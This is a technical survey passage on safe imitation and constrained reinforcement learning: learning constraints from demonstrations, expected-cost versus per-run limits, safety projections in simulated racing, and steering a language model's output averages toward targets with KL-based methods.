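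Junca and Leiva tested this on a shop that holds up to 15 units of stock. Ordering a unit costs 3, holding it costs 0.5 and selling it brings in 15. The expert acted as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, so it kept too little stock. The designer's guesses for ordering, holding and selling were 4, 2 and 14. With α = 0.1, the method recovered 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1, and its policy differed from the optimal one only at the five highest stock levels.

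In a further test, the guess was the true cost, so raising α necessarily brought the inferred cost closer to it. The learned policy beat the expert at every α from 0 to 0.5 and changed little, which suggests that the guess improved the inferred cost more than it improved the policy. On a grid world where the guess marked only half of the obstacles and goals, moderate regularisation showed the true costs more clearly. When α was too large, the inferred cost missed some areas that the guess had left out. Junca and Leiva have no rule for choosing α.

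Their method does not include an expected-cost limit. A designer could add one when planning for the inferred cost. An error in the inferred cost could then affect which permitted policy the learner chooses, but it could not make the learner exceed the limit, because the limit does not depend on the inferred cost.

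## When the cost must be inferred from demonstrations

Every method so far requires someone to specify the cost. Even when Shao and colleagues' learner did not know the limit, it could measure the cost of each step. In many tasks, though, the cost is as hard to write down as the reward, and the learner has to infer from behaviour alone what is safe.

### Mixtures of safe behaviours are safe

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), a method that learns from several demonstrators who have different goals but respect the same limits. For example, one driver turns left, another turns right, and a third is in a hurry, but all of them follow the same rules of the road. CoCoRL is not given the demonstrators' rewards, the costs or the limits. It assumes only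 that every demonstrator meets the limits and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features.

Let u be the unknown weights of one cost and b its limit, so that a policy's expected cost is u · Φ(π). Suppose that π₁ and π₂ both meet the limit, and that a mixture follows π₁ in a share α of its runs and π₂ in the rest. The mixture's expected cost is

α u · Φ(π₁) + (1−α) u · Φ(π₂) ≤ αb + (1−α)b = b

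The argument works for any u and b, so the learner doesn't need to know them. It also extends to any number of demonstrators and limits. The mixtures of the demonstrators' feature expectations form their convex hull. Any policy whose feature expectations lie in this hull is safe, even if it resembles none of the demonstrations.

The hull has flat faces, so a finite list of linear inequalities describes it. Each inequality can serve as a cost with a limit, and the learner can then maximise any new reward in an ordinary CMDP.

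Suppose the true rules allow a driver to speed at most 20% of the time and to follow too closely at most 20% of the time. One demonstrator speeds 20% of the time and never follows too closely, and the other does the reverse. With x for the share of time spent speeding and y for the share spent too close, the hull is the line segment between (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2):

x + y = 0.2, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

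A driver at (0.1, 0.1) is therefore provably safe. A driver at (0.2, 0.2) also obeys the rules, but the two demonstrations are not enough to prove it. They are not even enough to prove that a perfect driver at (0, 0) is safe, because nothing in them indicates that speeding is bad and driving slowly is fine. A third demonstration at (0, 0) would turn the segment into a triangle covering half of the true safe square, and a fourth at (0.2, 0.2) would complete the square.

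Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe given the same demonstrations. For any policy outside the hull, some costs and limits allow all the demonstrations but forbid that policy. The inequalities that define the hull are one example of such costs and limits.

### How many demonstrations it takes

The guarantee holds as long as the demonstrators are safe, but the hull may be too small to be useful unless they also pursue their own goals well. If a reward is linear in the features, some corner of the true safe set is optimal for it, so the learner loses no reward once the demonstrations include that corner. For a safe set with 16 corners, such as a four-dimensional box, Lindner and colleagues' theorem requires about 1,840 optimal demonstrators to give a 95% chance of no loss.

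The analysis also covers demonstrators who choose among safe policies at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of the return. With four features and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem then requires more than 10¹⁸ demonstrators. It shows that the loss disappears with enough demonstrators, but it gives no practical estimate of how many are needed.

The learner must also estimate each demonstrator's feature expectations from recorded runs. With 200 demonstrators, four features, four limits, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible cost, 95% confidence requires about 480 runs from each demonstrator under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. Lindner and colleagues' formula gives about 190, but its proof leaves out a square. They also describe a smaller hull that allows for sampling error, although it can be empty if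 there are too few runs.

### Why an inferred reward cannot replace the limits

Inverse reinforcement learning can fail to produce a safe policy, although it looks like a simpler option because an inferred reward could include penalties for whatever the demonstrators avoid. Lindner and colleagues give two counterexamples, both with one state and two actions. The limits allow each action at most half the time, so the only safe policy chooses each with probability one half.

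In the first counterexample, this policy is optimal only if the inferred reward is the same for both actions. But then always taking the first action is also optimal, and it breaks a limit. An entropy regulariser like the one in the last section would fix this, because it makes the even mixture the only optimal policy when the rewards are equal.

An entropy regulariser does not fix the second counterexample. Suppose two demonstrators both follow the even mixture, but one has the same reward for both actions and the other has a reward that is 1 higher for the second action. The designer wants a single penalty that makes the even mixture optimal for either demonstrator's reward. No such penalty exists, because it would have to be equal across the two actions for one demonstrator and 1 higher on the second action for the other.

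The penalty has the same weakness as a multiplier μ fixed in advance. A penalty just large enough to keep a driver within the speed limit on one trip may be too small when the driver has more reason to hurry.

### Tests on grids and at a junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells with limits on how much the agent could visit them. Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently found safe policies, and their returns approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning was safe, even though one of them knew the demonstrators' rewards.

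Another baseline stored the demonstrators' policies and chose the best one for each new reward. It matched CoCoRL in the original environment, where the demonstrators moved at random 20% of the time. When Lindner and colleagues removed this randomness, the stored policies broke the limits. CoCoRL stayed safe because it used the inferred limits to plan a new policy for the changed environment.

The experiments also used a simulated road junction with four true limits: 20% of steps for speeding, 20% for being too close to another car, 5% for collisions and 10% for leaving the road. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high returns. When its search found no policy inside the hull, it fell back on a controller that waits before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. The methods based on inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided collisions, which also reduced their reward,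 but ignored the speed limit and the required distance from other cars.

In one of the junction tests, all the demonstrators turned left or right and the learner had to go straight. CoCoRL could do this because the researchers built the hull from the four hazard features alone. They left out a feature that recorded whether a car had gone straight, which was zero in every demonstration. Including it would have made it zero throughout the hull, so CoCoRL could not have inferred from any number of turns that going straight was safe. The designer still has to list what might be dangerous, although the demonstrations determine how much of it is acceptable.

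### Demonstrations marked as bad

CoCoRL needs every demonstrator to be safe, but large collections of recordings usually include some unsafe behaviour. People may be able to pick out a few clearly bad recordings, such as a driver running a red light. Researchers call these non-preferred demonstrations.

SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the collection as a blend of safe and bad runs. Let λ_U be the occupancy measure of the whole collection, λ_N that of the marked runs, and p the share of the collection that is bad. The safe part is then

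λ_safe = (λ_U − p λ_N) / (1 − p)

Suppose a quarter of the runs are bad. If the whole collection spends 10% of its time on some state-action pair and the marked bad runs spend 30%, the safe runs spend (0.10 − 0.25 × 0.30)/0.75, or about 3.3%. SafeDICE estimates these ratios with a classifier, then clones the collection with extra weight on behaviour typical of the safe runs.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object that real runs do not divide neatly into safe and bad. A run that breaks the rules only moderately may behave differently from the marked runs, in which case the subtraction leaves it in the safe part.

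Their own method, OSIL, learns a cost for each state-action pair. It compares a five-step fragment of a marked run with one from the whole collection, and adjusts the costs to make the marked fragment likely to have the higher total. With C_N and C_U for the two totals, the probability that the marked fragment costs more is

exp(C_N) / (exp(C_N) + exp(C_U))

Some fragments from the collection are as bad as the marked ones, so some of these comparisons are wrong. But the marked runs are worse on average. For the four-legged robot Ant, their mean true cost was 460, compared with 122 for the collection.

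### From a KL bound to cloning with a cost term

OSIL's learner isn't given the reward either, and it cannot interact with the environment. Burnwal and colleagues assume that the runs in the collection earn high returns, and they bound how much return the learner's policy π can lose if it is similar to π_U, the policy that generated the collection.

1. The return of π_U minus that of π is the expected discounted sum, along the runs of π_U, of the advantages of its actions over what π usually does.
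2. The average advantage of π's own actions is zero, so π_U can gain only where it chooses differently. The random choices of the two policies can be paired so that they differ with probability equal to the total variation distance. If A is the largest advantage in absolute value, the gain in any state is at most 2A times that distance.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of the KL divergence.

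Adding up over time gives

return of π ≥ return of π_U − 2A/(1−γ) · √( maxₛ D(π_U ‖ π) )

The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a KL divergence of 0.02 in every state, it allows a loss of 28A. It still shows that making the KL divergence small limits the loss of return.

The largest divergence over all states is hard to compute, so Burnwal and colleagues replace it with the average over recorded states. This is a forward KL divergence, so minimising it is again behavioural cloning, which maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. With the learned cost added, the loss becomes

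−average of log π(a|s) + κ · Q(s₀, π(s₀))

where Q is the predicted future cost from the starting state s₀ and κ is a weight.

This loss does not include the original problem's limit on expected cost. The weight κ grows when the learner's first actions appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones and shrinks when they appear to have a lower cost. Because κ never reaches zero, the learner keeps trading imitation for safety at every level of cost.

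A numerical limit would have little meaning with this learned cost, because adding the same amount to the cost of every step changes the expected total but not any comparison between fragments of equal length. The marked runs can show which behaviour is worse, but not how much of it is acceptable.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks with up to 50 marked runs each. They report that it outperformed the best baseline by a factor of nearly 2.8 in safety. Zero on their safety scale is the cost of a reference method that was given the true rewards and costs, so this factor doesn't mean 2.8 times fewer violations.

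On the three tasks with speed limits, replacing the learned cost with the true one made almost no difference. On two navigation tasks, the learned cost led to safe policies with lower rewards. The marked runs in those tasks had higher returns than the collection as a whole, so the cost model may have learned to penalise progress towards the goal as well as danger.

### Staying close to an expert who respects the constraints

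In other tasks, the learner is given the reward but not the constraints. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers the constraints from the expert's demonstrations by alternating between two steps. It trains a policy to maximise the reward under its current cost estimate, then adjusts the estimate so that this policy has a high cost while the expert's cost stays low. For example, if the policy cuts across a lawn that the expert walks around, ICRL raises the cost of crossing the lawn.

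Repeating these steps takes a lot of computation. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) uses no cost function. Its method, SCOPIL, maximises the task reward while keeping the learner close to an expert who respects the constraints. It measures closeness by forward KL, which can be computed, up to a constant, from the learner's probability for each recorded action. Reverse KL would also require the expert's probability for each of the learner's actions. The demonstrations do not give these probabilities, so the learner would have to use a classifier to estimate the ratio between its probabilities and the expert's, as in GAIL.

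Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SCOPIL on a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole. In the simplest version, the ball had to stay above a line and outside a circle, and the learner had recordings of 40 games.

| Learner | Violations per game | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPIL | 0.087 | −13.46 |
| ICRL | 1.54 | −11.88 |
| Reward only | 1.99 | −11.31 |

SCOPIL had far fewer violations but a somewhat lower reward. Although ICRL trained for eight times as many steps, its policy often cut through the circle, which the expert went around on either side. SCOPIL's policy could represent both routes, and in a test with equal numbers of demonstrations on each side, it averaged 0.025 violations per game.

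With seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations per game, while the 40 demonstrations contained two in total. Forward KL does not directly limit violations, and a small difference from the expert can cross a line. These games also began from the same positions as the demonstrations, so they were a fairly easy test.

### Scoring states by reward and familiarity

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) brings a judgement about safety back into the reward. It starts from a version of ICRL that estimates the probability that each step is safe and multiplies these probabilities to score a whole run. A single step rated at 0.01 makes the run look almost certainly unsafe, however well the agent recovers afterwards. This version can also accept too much risk, because a run's likelihood grows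 exponentially with its reward. An extra reward of 0.7 is enough to offset a step with a 50% chance of being unsafe.

Their alternative, SafeQIL, scores individual steps. Let z(s) be a classifier's estimate of the probability that state s belongs to the states in the demonstrations. The reward for a step is

z(s) · task reward + (1 − z(s)) · penalty

where the penalty is a number no greater than zero. Suppose a robot passes through two unfamiliar states, each with z = 0 and a penalty of −1, before returning to familiar states where its future rewards are worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the value of the first unfamiliar state is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. The robot therefore has a reason to return to familiar states after a mistake, which it might not have if one bad step condemned the whole run.

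SafeQIL also compares each unfamiliar state with the nearest demonstrated one and penalises the learner for giving the unfamiliar state a higher value. The penalty makes a large predicted reward less likely to outweigh the uncertainty about safety.

But z(s) measures how familiar a state is, and an unfamiliar state may be harmless. Like reverse KL, SafeQIL discourages anything the expert never did, although its penalty is finite.

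### Dangerous or useless?

Suppose an expert delivery robot never enters a side room. The demonstrations look the same whether the room is dangerous or the robot has nothing to deliver there.

CoCoRL keeps the learner out of the room if the features record entering it, because nobody has shown that the room is safe. ICRL usually looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations, so it would not forbid a room that the expert had no reason to enter. This does little harm while the task stays the same, since the learner has no reason to enter either. But a new task may require a delivery there, and the learner would then go in without evidence that it is safe.

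Marking bad runs helps only if the marked runs are unsafe, not just low in reward. When Burnwal and colleagues added low-reward runs to the marked set in two tasks, none of the methods they compared learned a safe policy. An agent can earn low reward in many ways, such as standing still or driving in circles, so a small marked set that includes these runs has too few examples of unsafe behavior.

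If the experts are optimal, what they avoid can be stronger evidence. Lindner and colleagues show this for experts whose rewards are linear in the features. Suppose two drivers differ only in the time they spend in the fast lane, 10% for one and 30% for the other. The second driver could have chosen 10%, so if he isn't indifferent, he prefers more time in the fast lane. He still stopped at 30%, so any policy that spends more time there in the same environment must be unsafe.

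Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use the same kind of evidence when the reward is known. They rely on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at an optimum under constraints. For one action and one constraint c ≤ 0, the conditions require that

slope of reward = m × slope of c, with m ≥ 0, and m = 0 if c < 0

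If a driver stays at 50 even though his reward increases with speed, the multiplier m must be positive, so he must be exactly at the limit.

The Counterfactual KKT method first learns a model of the environment's dynamics from the expert's recorded transitions. It then uses the model to find behaviour close to the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as forbidden. For example, driving at 60 would have earned more reward, so it becomes an artificial violation, and nobody has to drive that fast to produce it. Driving at 20 is also missing from the demonstrations, but it would have lowered the reward, so its absence is not evidence of a constraint. A neural network then learns the constraint from the demonstrations and the artificial violations.

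Zhang and colleagues report that in simulated robot tasks this method produced safer behaviour than existing offline ICRL methods, which may need recordings of unsafe behaviour. It resolves whether a place the expert avoided is dangerous or merely useless when going there would have increased the expert's reward. If the expert had nothing to gain from the side room, the room could still be either.

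The method can also infer constraints that do not exist. An expert who misses a faster route, or who drives slowly because he dislikes noise, appears to be obeying a rule. A dynamics model that overestimates how fast a car can take a bend can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues analyse how such model errors affect the result when the formula for the constraint is known except for its parameters.

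Their constraint applies at every step, which makes the inference simpler than it would be for an expected-cost limit. A driver who may speed 20% of the time will sometimes keep to the speed limit because he has used his allowance elsewhere. Speeding at that moment would have increased his reward, but it isn't forbidden in itself, and the same action may appear elsewhere in his demonstrations.

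## Average cost against limits on every run: autonomous racing

A driver who may speed 20% of the time can speed for a fifth of every trip, or for the whole of one trip in five. Under an expected-cost limit, both count as equally safe, because the limit applies only to the average over many runs.

If the limit on average cost is 1, a robot may have a cost of 1 on every run, or a cost of 100 on one run in a hundred and 0 on the rest. The limit does restrict how often disasters can happen. Costs are never negative here, so if more than 1% of runs cost 100 or more, the average must exceed 1. But the limit doesn't cap the cost of a single run.

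*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent gains one unit of reward and does one unit of damage each time it goes left, until it goes right. If no run may exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the optimal policy in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies earn an average reward of 5. The second does no damage in 17% of runs, more than 5 units in 33% and at least 20 units in 2.6%.

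Going left exactly five times also meets the expected-damage limit, so the limit allows the agent to gamble but doesn't require it. Counting to five takes memory, and the methods in the earlier sections mostly look for policies that depend only on the current state.

### When an average is enough

For fuel or wear, the designer usually cares about the average. A company with a thousand delivery robots pays for their total battery wear, so an easy trip for one robot offsets a hard trip for another. Because expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, limiting it keeps the imitation problem convex. The limit is also easy to check when costs vary little between runs. With a standard deviation of 2, for example, 400 test runs give the average to within about 0.2.

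Collisions are different because a hundred uneventful trips do not make up for hitting someone. The average cost is also harder to estimate when costs are rare and large. If each run has a 1% chance of a cost of 100, there is a 37% chance that 100 test runs will show no cost.

One stricter option, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes, is to require every run to stay within a budget ξ:

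Pr( Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ ξ ) = 1

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists two other kinds of constraint. The agent may have to avoid a set of unsafe states, or keep the cost of every step below a threshold, as in planetary exploration or healthcare.

A limit on the probability of an unsafe run, like Zhou and Li's, lies between these and an ordinary average. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* tested one on a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 for the whole landing. The lander stayed safe throughout 84.3% of landings with no limit, 89.0% with a limit on cumulative cost, and 93.3% and 95.3% with two versions of the probability limit. Both kinds of limit used a threshold of 95%, but the cumulative limit applied it to safe steps and the probability limit to safe landings, which may explain part of the difference.

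A strict limit, one that must hold with probability one, is impossible to meet if a gust of wind can push the robot into a hazard whatever it does. Testing also cannot confirm that a policy meets such a limit. A policy that crashes in 1% of its runs still has a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without a crash.

### Pulling a racing policy towards safe actions

Cao and Borrelli apply a limit to every state. In their racing task, an action is safe if the car can still stay on the track afterwards. A car that is on the track now may already be going too fast for the next bend. The projection of an unsafe action is the safe action closest to it. If steering angles from 10 to 20 degrees are safe and the network outputs 7 degrees, the projection is 10 degrees.

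A safety filter makes this correction while the car is driving. Cao and Borrelli object that a poor policy triggers the filter often, and the car may then drift far from the behaviour it was supposed to imitate. They use the projections only in training, so that the network can drive without a filter.

1. Take one gradient step that moves the network's actions towards the expert's.
2. Compute the projections of the network's current actions in a sample of states.
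3. Take one gradient step that moves the actions towards those projections.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then return to step 1.

In the racing experiment, the number of safety steps per imitation step grew from one to eight during training.

The usual alternative adds a penalty to the imitation loss, equal to a weight w times half the squared distance from the safe set. Suppose that an action is a single number v, the expert chooses 1, and only values up to 0 are safe. The loss is then

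½(v − 1)² + (w/2)v²

for any v above zero, and it is lowest at v = 1/(1+w). A weight of 10 leaves the action at 0.09, and no finite weight brings it to zero, because the penalty is flat at the edge of the safe set. A large weight also requires smaller gradient steps. With alternating steps, suppose each imitation step covers a tenth of the distance to the expert and each safety step halves the overshoot. Eight safety steps then leave the action at about 0.0004.

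### Why the analysis does not cover racing

Cao and Borrelli prove that the network's actions in the training states approach the safe set as the number of safety steps grows. The proof assumes a fixed set of training states, a convex set of safe actions in each state and exact projections. It also assumes that each safety step moves the actions roughly in the intended direction. A neural network may not meet this last assumption, because all states share the same parameters, so correcting the steering in a bend can change it on the straight.

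Let κ_S be the sine of the angle between the intended change in the actions, taken over all the training states together, and the actual change. It is zero if the step does exactly what it should. Let κ be a similar measure of error for the imitation step. If κ + κ_S is below 1, the network's final distance from the best safe imitation is at most

(κ + κ_S) / (1 − κ − κ_S) · d

where d is the distance from the demonstrations to the safe set. With κ and κ_S both at 0.25, the bound is equal to d, so the network may end up as far from the best safe imitation as the demonstrations are from safety.

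In racing, the filter changed only 6% to 7.5% of the actions in the safety steps. Between 88% and 95% of the squared change in the network's actions occurred in states that needed no correction. This puts κ_S at about 0.94 or more, and Cao and Borrelli conclude that the condition fails. The other assumptions also fail, because the set of safe actions is not convex, the filter approximates each projection by testing 57 candidate actions, and the training states change as the learner drives.

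In a simpler control task, the results depended heavily on how often the learner's choices needed correcting. When the learner planned 20 steps ahead, about 70% of its unconstrained plans needed correcting, and alternating steps reduced the share of episodes that went out of bounds from 58% to 1% or less. When it chose one action at a time, only 1.5% of states needed a correction, and extra safety steps did not bring it closer to the best safe policy.

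### The racing results

The expert was a fast but not very safe controller that plans ahead. During data collection, the learner gradually took over the driving while the expert supplied the action it would have taken in each state. Cao and Borrelli then tested each trained network from 120 starting positions, for up to 12 laps each. An episode counted as a violation if the car went more than 0.55 metres from the centre line or turned more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the track.

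| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Average lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with a filter while driving | 0% | 5.219 |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Weighted penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Weighted penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Alternating steps, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Alternating steps reduced the share of violating episodes from 15.3% to 1.0% without slowing the car. The lap times include only laps completed before the first violation, so leaving the track does not worsen a method's lap time. All seven violations with alternating steps came from two of the six networks trained that way.

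The weighted penalty at its best weight matched these lap times but had about six times as many violations. Adjusting the weight during training, as in a primal-dual method, still left violations in 13% to 16% of episodes. Alternating training also has a weight, which sets the size of the safety steps. With weights of 1 or less, 12.7% of episodes had a violation, compared with 1.2% for weights of 10 and 100. The designer therefore needs a large enough weight, but not an exact value.

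The theory does not apply, so the improvement must have another explanation. Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation, without safety steps, on data that one version of their method had collected. These networks had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for networks trained on data from plain imitation. The safety steps therefore help largely by changing which states the learner visits and queries the expert about.

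This takes much more computation. Each imitation step can involve up to eight safety steps, and each safety step runs the filter on 16 states. For each state, the filter may simulate 57 candidate actions for 15 steps, so the worst case is about 109,000 simulated steps per imitation step. When the penalty method used the filter equally often, its violations at a weight of 10 fell from 20.7% to 5.7%, but its laps were still about 0.05 seconds slower.

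A 1% violation rate also doesn't guarantee that every run stays within the limits. A run of twelve laps takes about a minute, so the car would leave the track or turn around roughly once every 1.7 hours of driving. Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback.

### When the limits cannot all be met

The more states a limit covers, the more likely it is to conflict with another limit. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) considers a car that must stop for pedestrians without accelerating or braking too hard. To stop from speed v within a distance d, the car must brake at a rate of at least v²/(2d). At a speed of 1.8 with 0.54 units of free road, that rate is 3.0. If the acceleration limit is 2.5, no policy can meet both requirements.

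In this situation, an ordinary Lagrangian method keeps raising its multipliers. The same would happen for the robot in the hall with an expected-cost limit of 0.5, since its lowest possible cost is 1. Removing the emergency stops from the demonstrations would remove the conflict from the training data, but Andrews and colleagues point out that the learner needs an example in these critical situations.

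The approach uses an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier for each limit with a squared penalty for violating it. Earlier work had shown that, for convex problems, this method converges even if the limits conflict. It relaxes the limits by the smallest total amount that makes them compatible, then imitates the expert as closely as the relaxed limits allow. With equal penalties, the car in the example brakes at a rate between 2.5 and 3.0 and violates both limits.

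Andrews and colleagues give the limits different priorities by making the penalty for hard braking ever smaller relative to the penalty for endangering a pedestrian. In their experiment, the ratio fell from 1/3 to 1/45 over 15 rounds. They prove that, in the convex case, the method then approaches the policy that

- meets the pedestrian limit, provided that some policy can
- exceeds the acceleration limit as little as possible, given the first requirement
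- imitates the expert as closely as possible, given the other two.

The car in the example therefore brakes at 3.0.

They tested this on a simulated track where a pedestrian sometimes steps onto a crossing. The expert hit the pedestrian in 18% of runs. A learner with only the acceleration limit hit the pedestrian in 31%, because it could not brake hard enough, and a learner that gave both limits equal priority did so in 14%. A learner that put the pedestrian limit first had no collisions in 2,000 runs. No learner had the pedestrian limit alone, so the experiment does not show how much the lower-priority acceleration limit improved the driving. The proof also assumes convexity in the space of policies, which a neural network does not provide.

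### Half of all runs or half of every run

The imitation objective, like a limit on expected cost, can hide differences between runs. Suppose an expert driver turns left at a junction in half of all runs and right in the rest, then stays on the chosen road. With γ = 0.9, the expert's average occupancy is 0.1 at the junction and 0.45 on each road. A learner that flips a coin at the junction matches this exactly, so its distance from the expert is zero.

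But no single run matches the average. A run to the left has an occupancy of 0.1 at the junction, 0.9 on the left road and 0 on the right. Its squared Euclidean distance from the expert's average is 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405, and a run to the right gives the same value. A learner that always turns left also scores 0.405 on every run, so we cannot distinguish it from a learner that copies the expert perfectly by measuring one run at a time. The reverse KL is about 0.62 for either run, and the forward KL is infinite.

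The expert's own runs also score 0.405, so matching the average is the better aim for this driver. It is the wrong aim for a guard robot that should spend half of each night in each of two buildings, because a robot that chooses one building by coin flip each evening and stays there until morning has the right average but leaves the other building unguarded all night.

This problem affects the distance but not the expected cost, which is linear. If the distance is convex, the average of the distances for single runs is at least as large as the distance for the average of those runs, and usually larger. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that optimising the distance for the average can cause a significant error when the number of runs is finite, as it always is in practice.

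In general, the difference does not disappear for infinitely long runs, although that work suggested it would. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows this using a junction like this one, where the agent takes one branch and stays on it for the rest of the run. The difference shrinks as the agent pools more runs, and for the coin-flipping driver it is 0.405/K after K runs.

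To do well within a single run, the agent has to remember what it has already done, such as how long the guard robot has spent in each building. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove that keeping a running total of the occupancy is enough, but that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for every case. They use Monte-Carlo tree search to plan each action during the run. On FrozenLake, a small grid world, the average squared distance from the expert in one run was 0.02 with this planning and 0.05 with the policy that was best on average. On a taxi task, planning this way made no difference.

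### Making bad runs count for more

The average distance over single runs is still an average, so it can hide a few very bad runs. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, replace it with the entropic risk measure. If Z is the result of one run, with lower values better, the measure is

(1/β) log E[ exp(βZ) ]

When β is close to zero, the risk is almost equal to the average cost. As β grows, the worst runs count for more. The robot with a cost of 100 on one run in a hundred has an average cost of 1, but its risk is 1.7 at β = 0.01 and 54 at β = 0.1. A robot with a cost of 1 on every run has a risk of 1 at any β.

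*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos et al., 2026) applies the measure to squared Euclidean distance from a demonstration on a 10-by-10 grid with patches of difficult terrain. An agent on a patch has a 10% chance of getting trapped, and a trapped agent has only a 1% chance of getting free. The demonstration crosses every patch without getting trapped, so the learner has to decide how closely to follow an example that relied on luck.

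| Risk aversion β | Average distance | Worst of 128 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.106 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |

Raising β to 1 reduced the worst distance by a fifth and hardly changed the average. Raising it to 500 roughly halved the worst distance but nearly doubled the average. The most cautious learner avoided difficult terrain for about the first 40 steps and entered it later, when discounting made getting trapped count for less.

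This makes imitation more reliable but does not make the learner safe. The experiment penalizes getting trapped only because a trapped run differs from the demonstration, and it sets no separate limit on cost. A designer worried about accidents would have to apply the risk measure to the cost as well.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, treat the expert's attitude to risk as part of what the learner should copy. Their learner matches the whole distribution of the expert's returns, measured by the Wasserstein distance, and again needs some memory of the run so far. If the return is the negative of a cost, this learner can distinguish an expert with a cost of 1 on every run from one with a cost of 100 on one run in a hundred. It would copy either expert, so preventing the second expert's runs with a cost of 100 would still require a separate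 limit.

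## Language models held close to a reference model under an expected constraint

A language model writes text by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used so far, the state is the text up to that point and the action is the next token. Each state contains everything written before it, so the probabilities of complete texts determine the occupancy measure. We can therefore compare two models by how likely each is to write a given text.

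A reference model takes the expert's place. It is usually the model as it was before further training. Developers want that training to change one aspect of what the model writes and leave the rest alone.

### The closest model with the required averages

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied this idea to bias. The reference model was a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with extra training on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and the target was 50%. Like an expected-cost limit, this requirement applies to an average, so no single biography can break it, but here the average has to equal the target.

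In general, the designer chooses some features φ(x) of a text x and the average m that each should have. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference model writes x. The task is to find the distribution p with the smallest D(p ‖ π₀) among those with the required averages. This is reverse KL as defined here, although Khalifa and colleagues call it forward KL. The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, as in the three-route problem:

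p(x) = π₀(x) exp(w · φ(x)) / Z

To see that nothing else is closer, let g be any distribution with the required averages. Then

D(g ‖ π₀) − D(g ‖ p) = Σ g(x) log( p(x)/π₀(x) ) = w · m − log Z

The right side is the same for every such g. When g is p itself, the left side is D(p ‖ π₀), so

D(g ‖ π₀) = D(g ‖ p) + D(p ‖ π₀)

and every g other than p is further from the reference.

For the biographies, φ is 1 if the subject is a woman and 0 otherwise. The two groups have equal weight if 0.074 exp(w) = 0.926, so exp(w) is about 12.5. After division by Z, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before, and every other biography is about half as likely. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so the target keeps the reference model's fluency. If the designer requires a feature in every text, w grows without limit and the target becomes the filtered model, which is the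 reference model with all texts that lack the feature removed.

Forward KL gives the same target in this example, because it also scales each probability by a factor that depends only on the feature. Squared Euclidean distance would add the same amount of probability to every possible text that counts as a biography of a woman, however badly written. Nearly all of these texts are nonsense, so about 43% of the output would be nonsense.

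### Training a model towards the target

The formula gives the relative probability of any two complete texts, but it does not provide a way to generate text token by token. A second step therefore trains a model π to approximate p by minimising the forward KL divergence D(p ‖ π).

1. Draw a text x from a sampling model, which is the reference model at first.
2. Increase the log-probability that π gives to x, with a step proportional to p(x) divided by the sampling model's probability of x.
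3. Once π is closer to p than the sampling model is, use π as the sampling model.

The method thus uses reverse KL to choose the target and forward KL to approach it.

Training raised the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to about 36% (the paper gives both 35.6% and 36.7%). Some of the shortfall from 50% may come from the first step, in which Khalifa and colleagues adjusted w until the squared error in the averages was below 0.01. That tolerance allows a target as low as 40%. In a second experiment, they set goals for four professions at once. The share of biographies about scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20%, half the goal of 40%, while the share about athletes fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to the goal of 10%.

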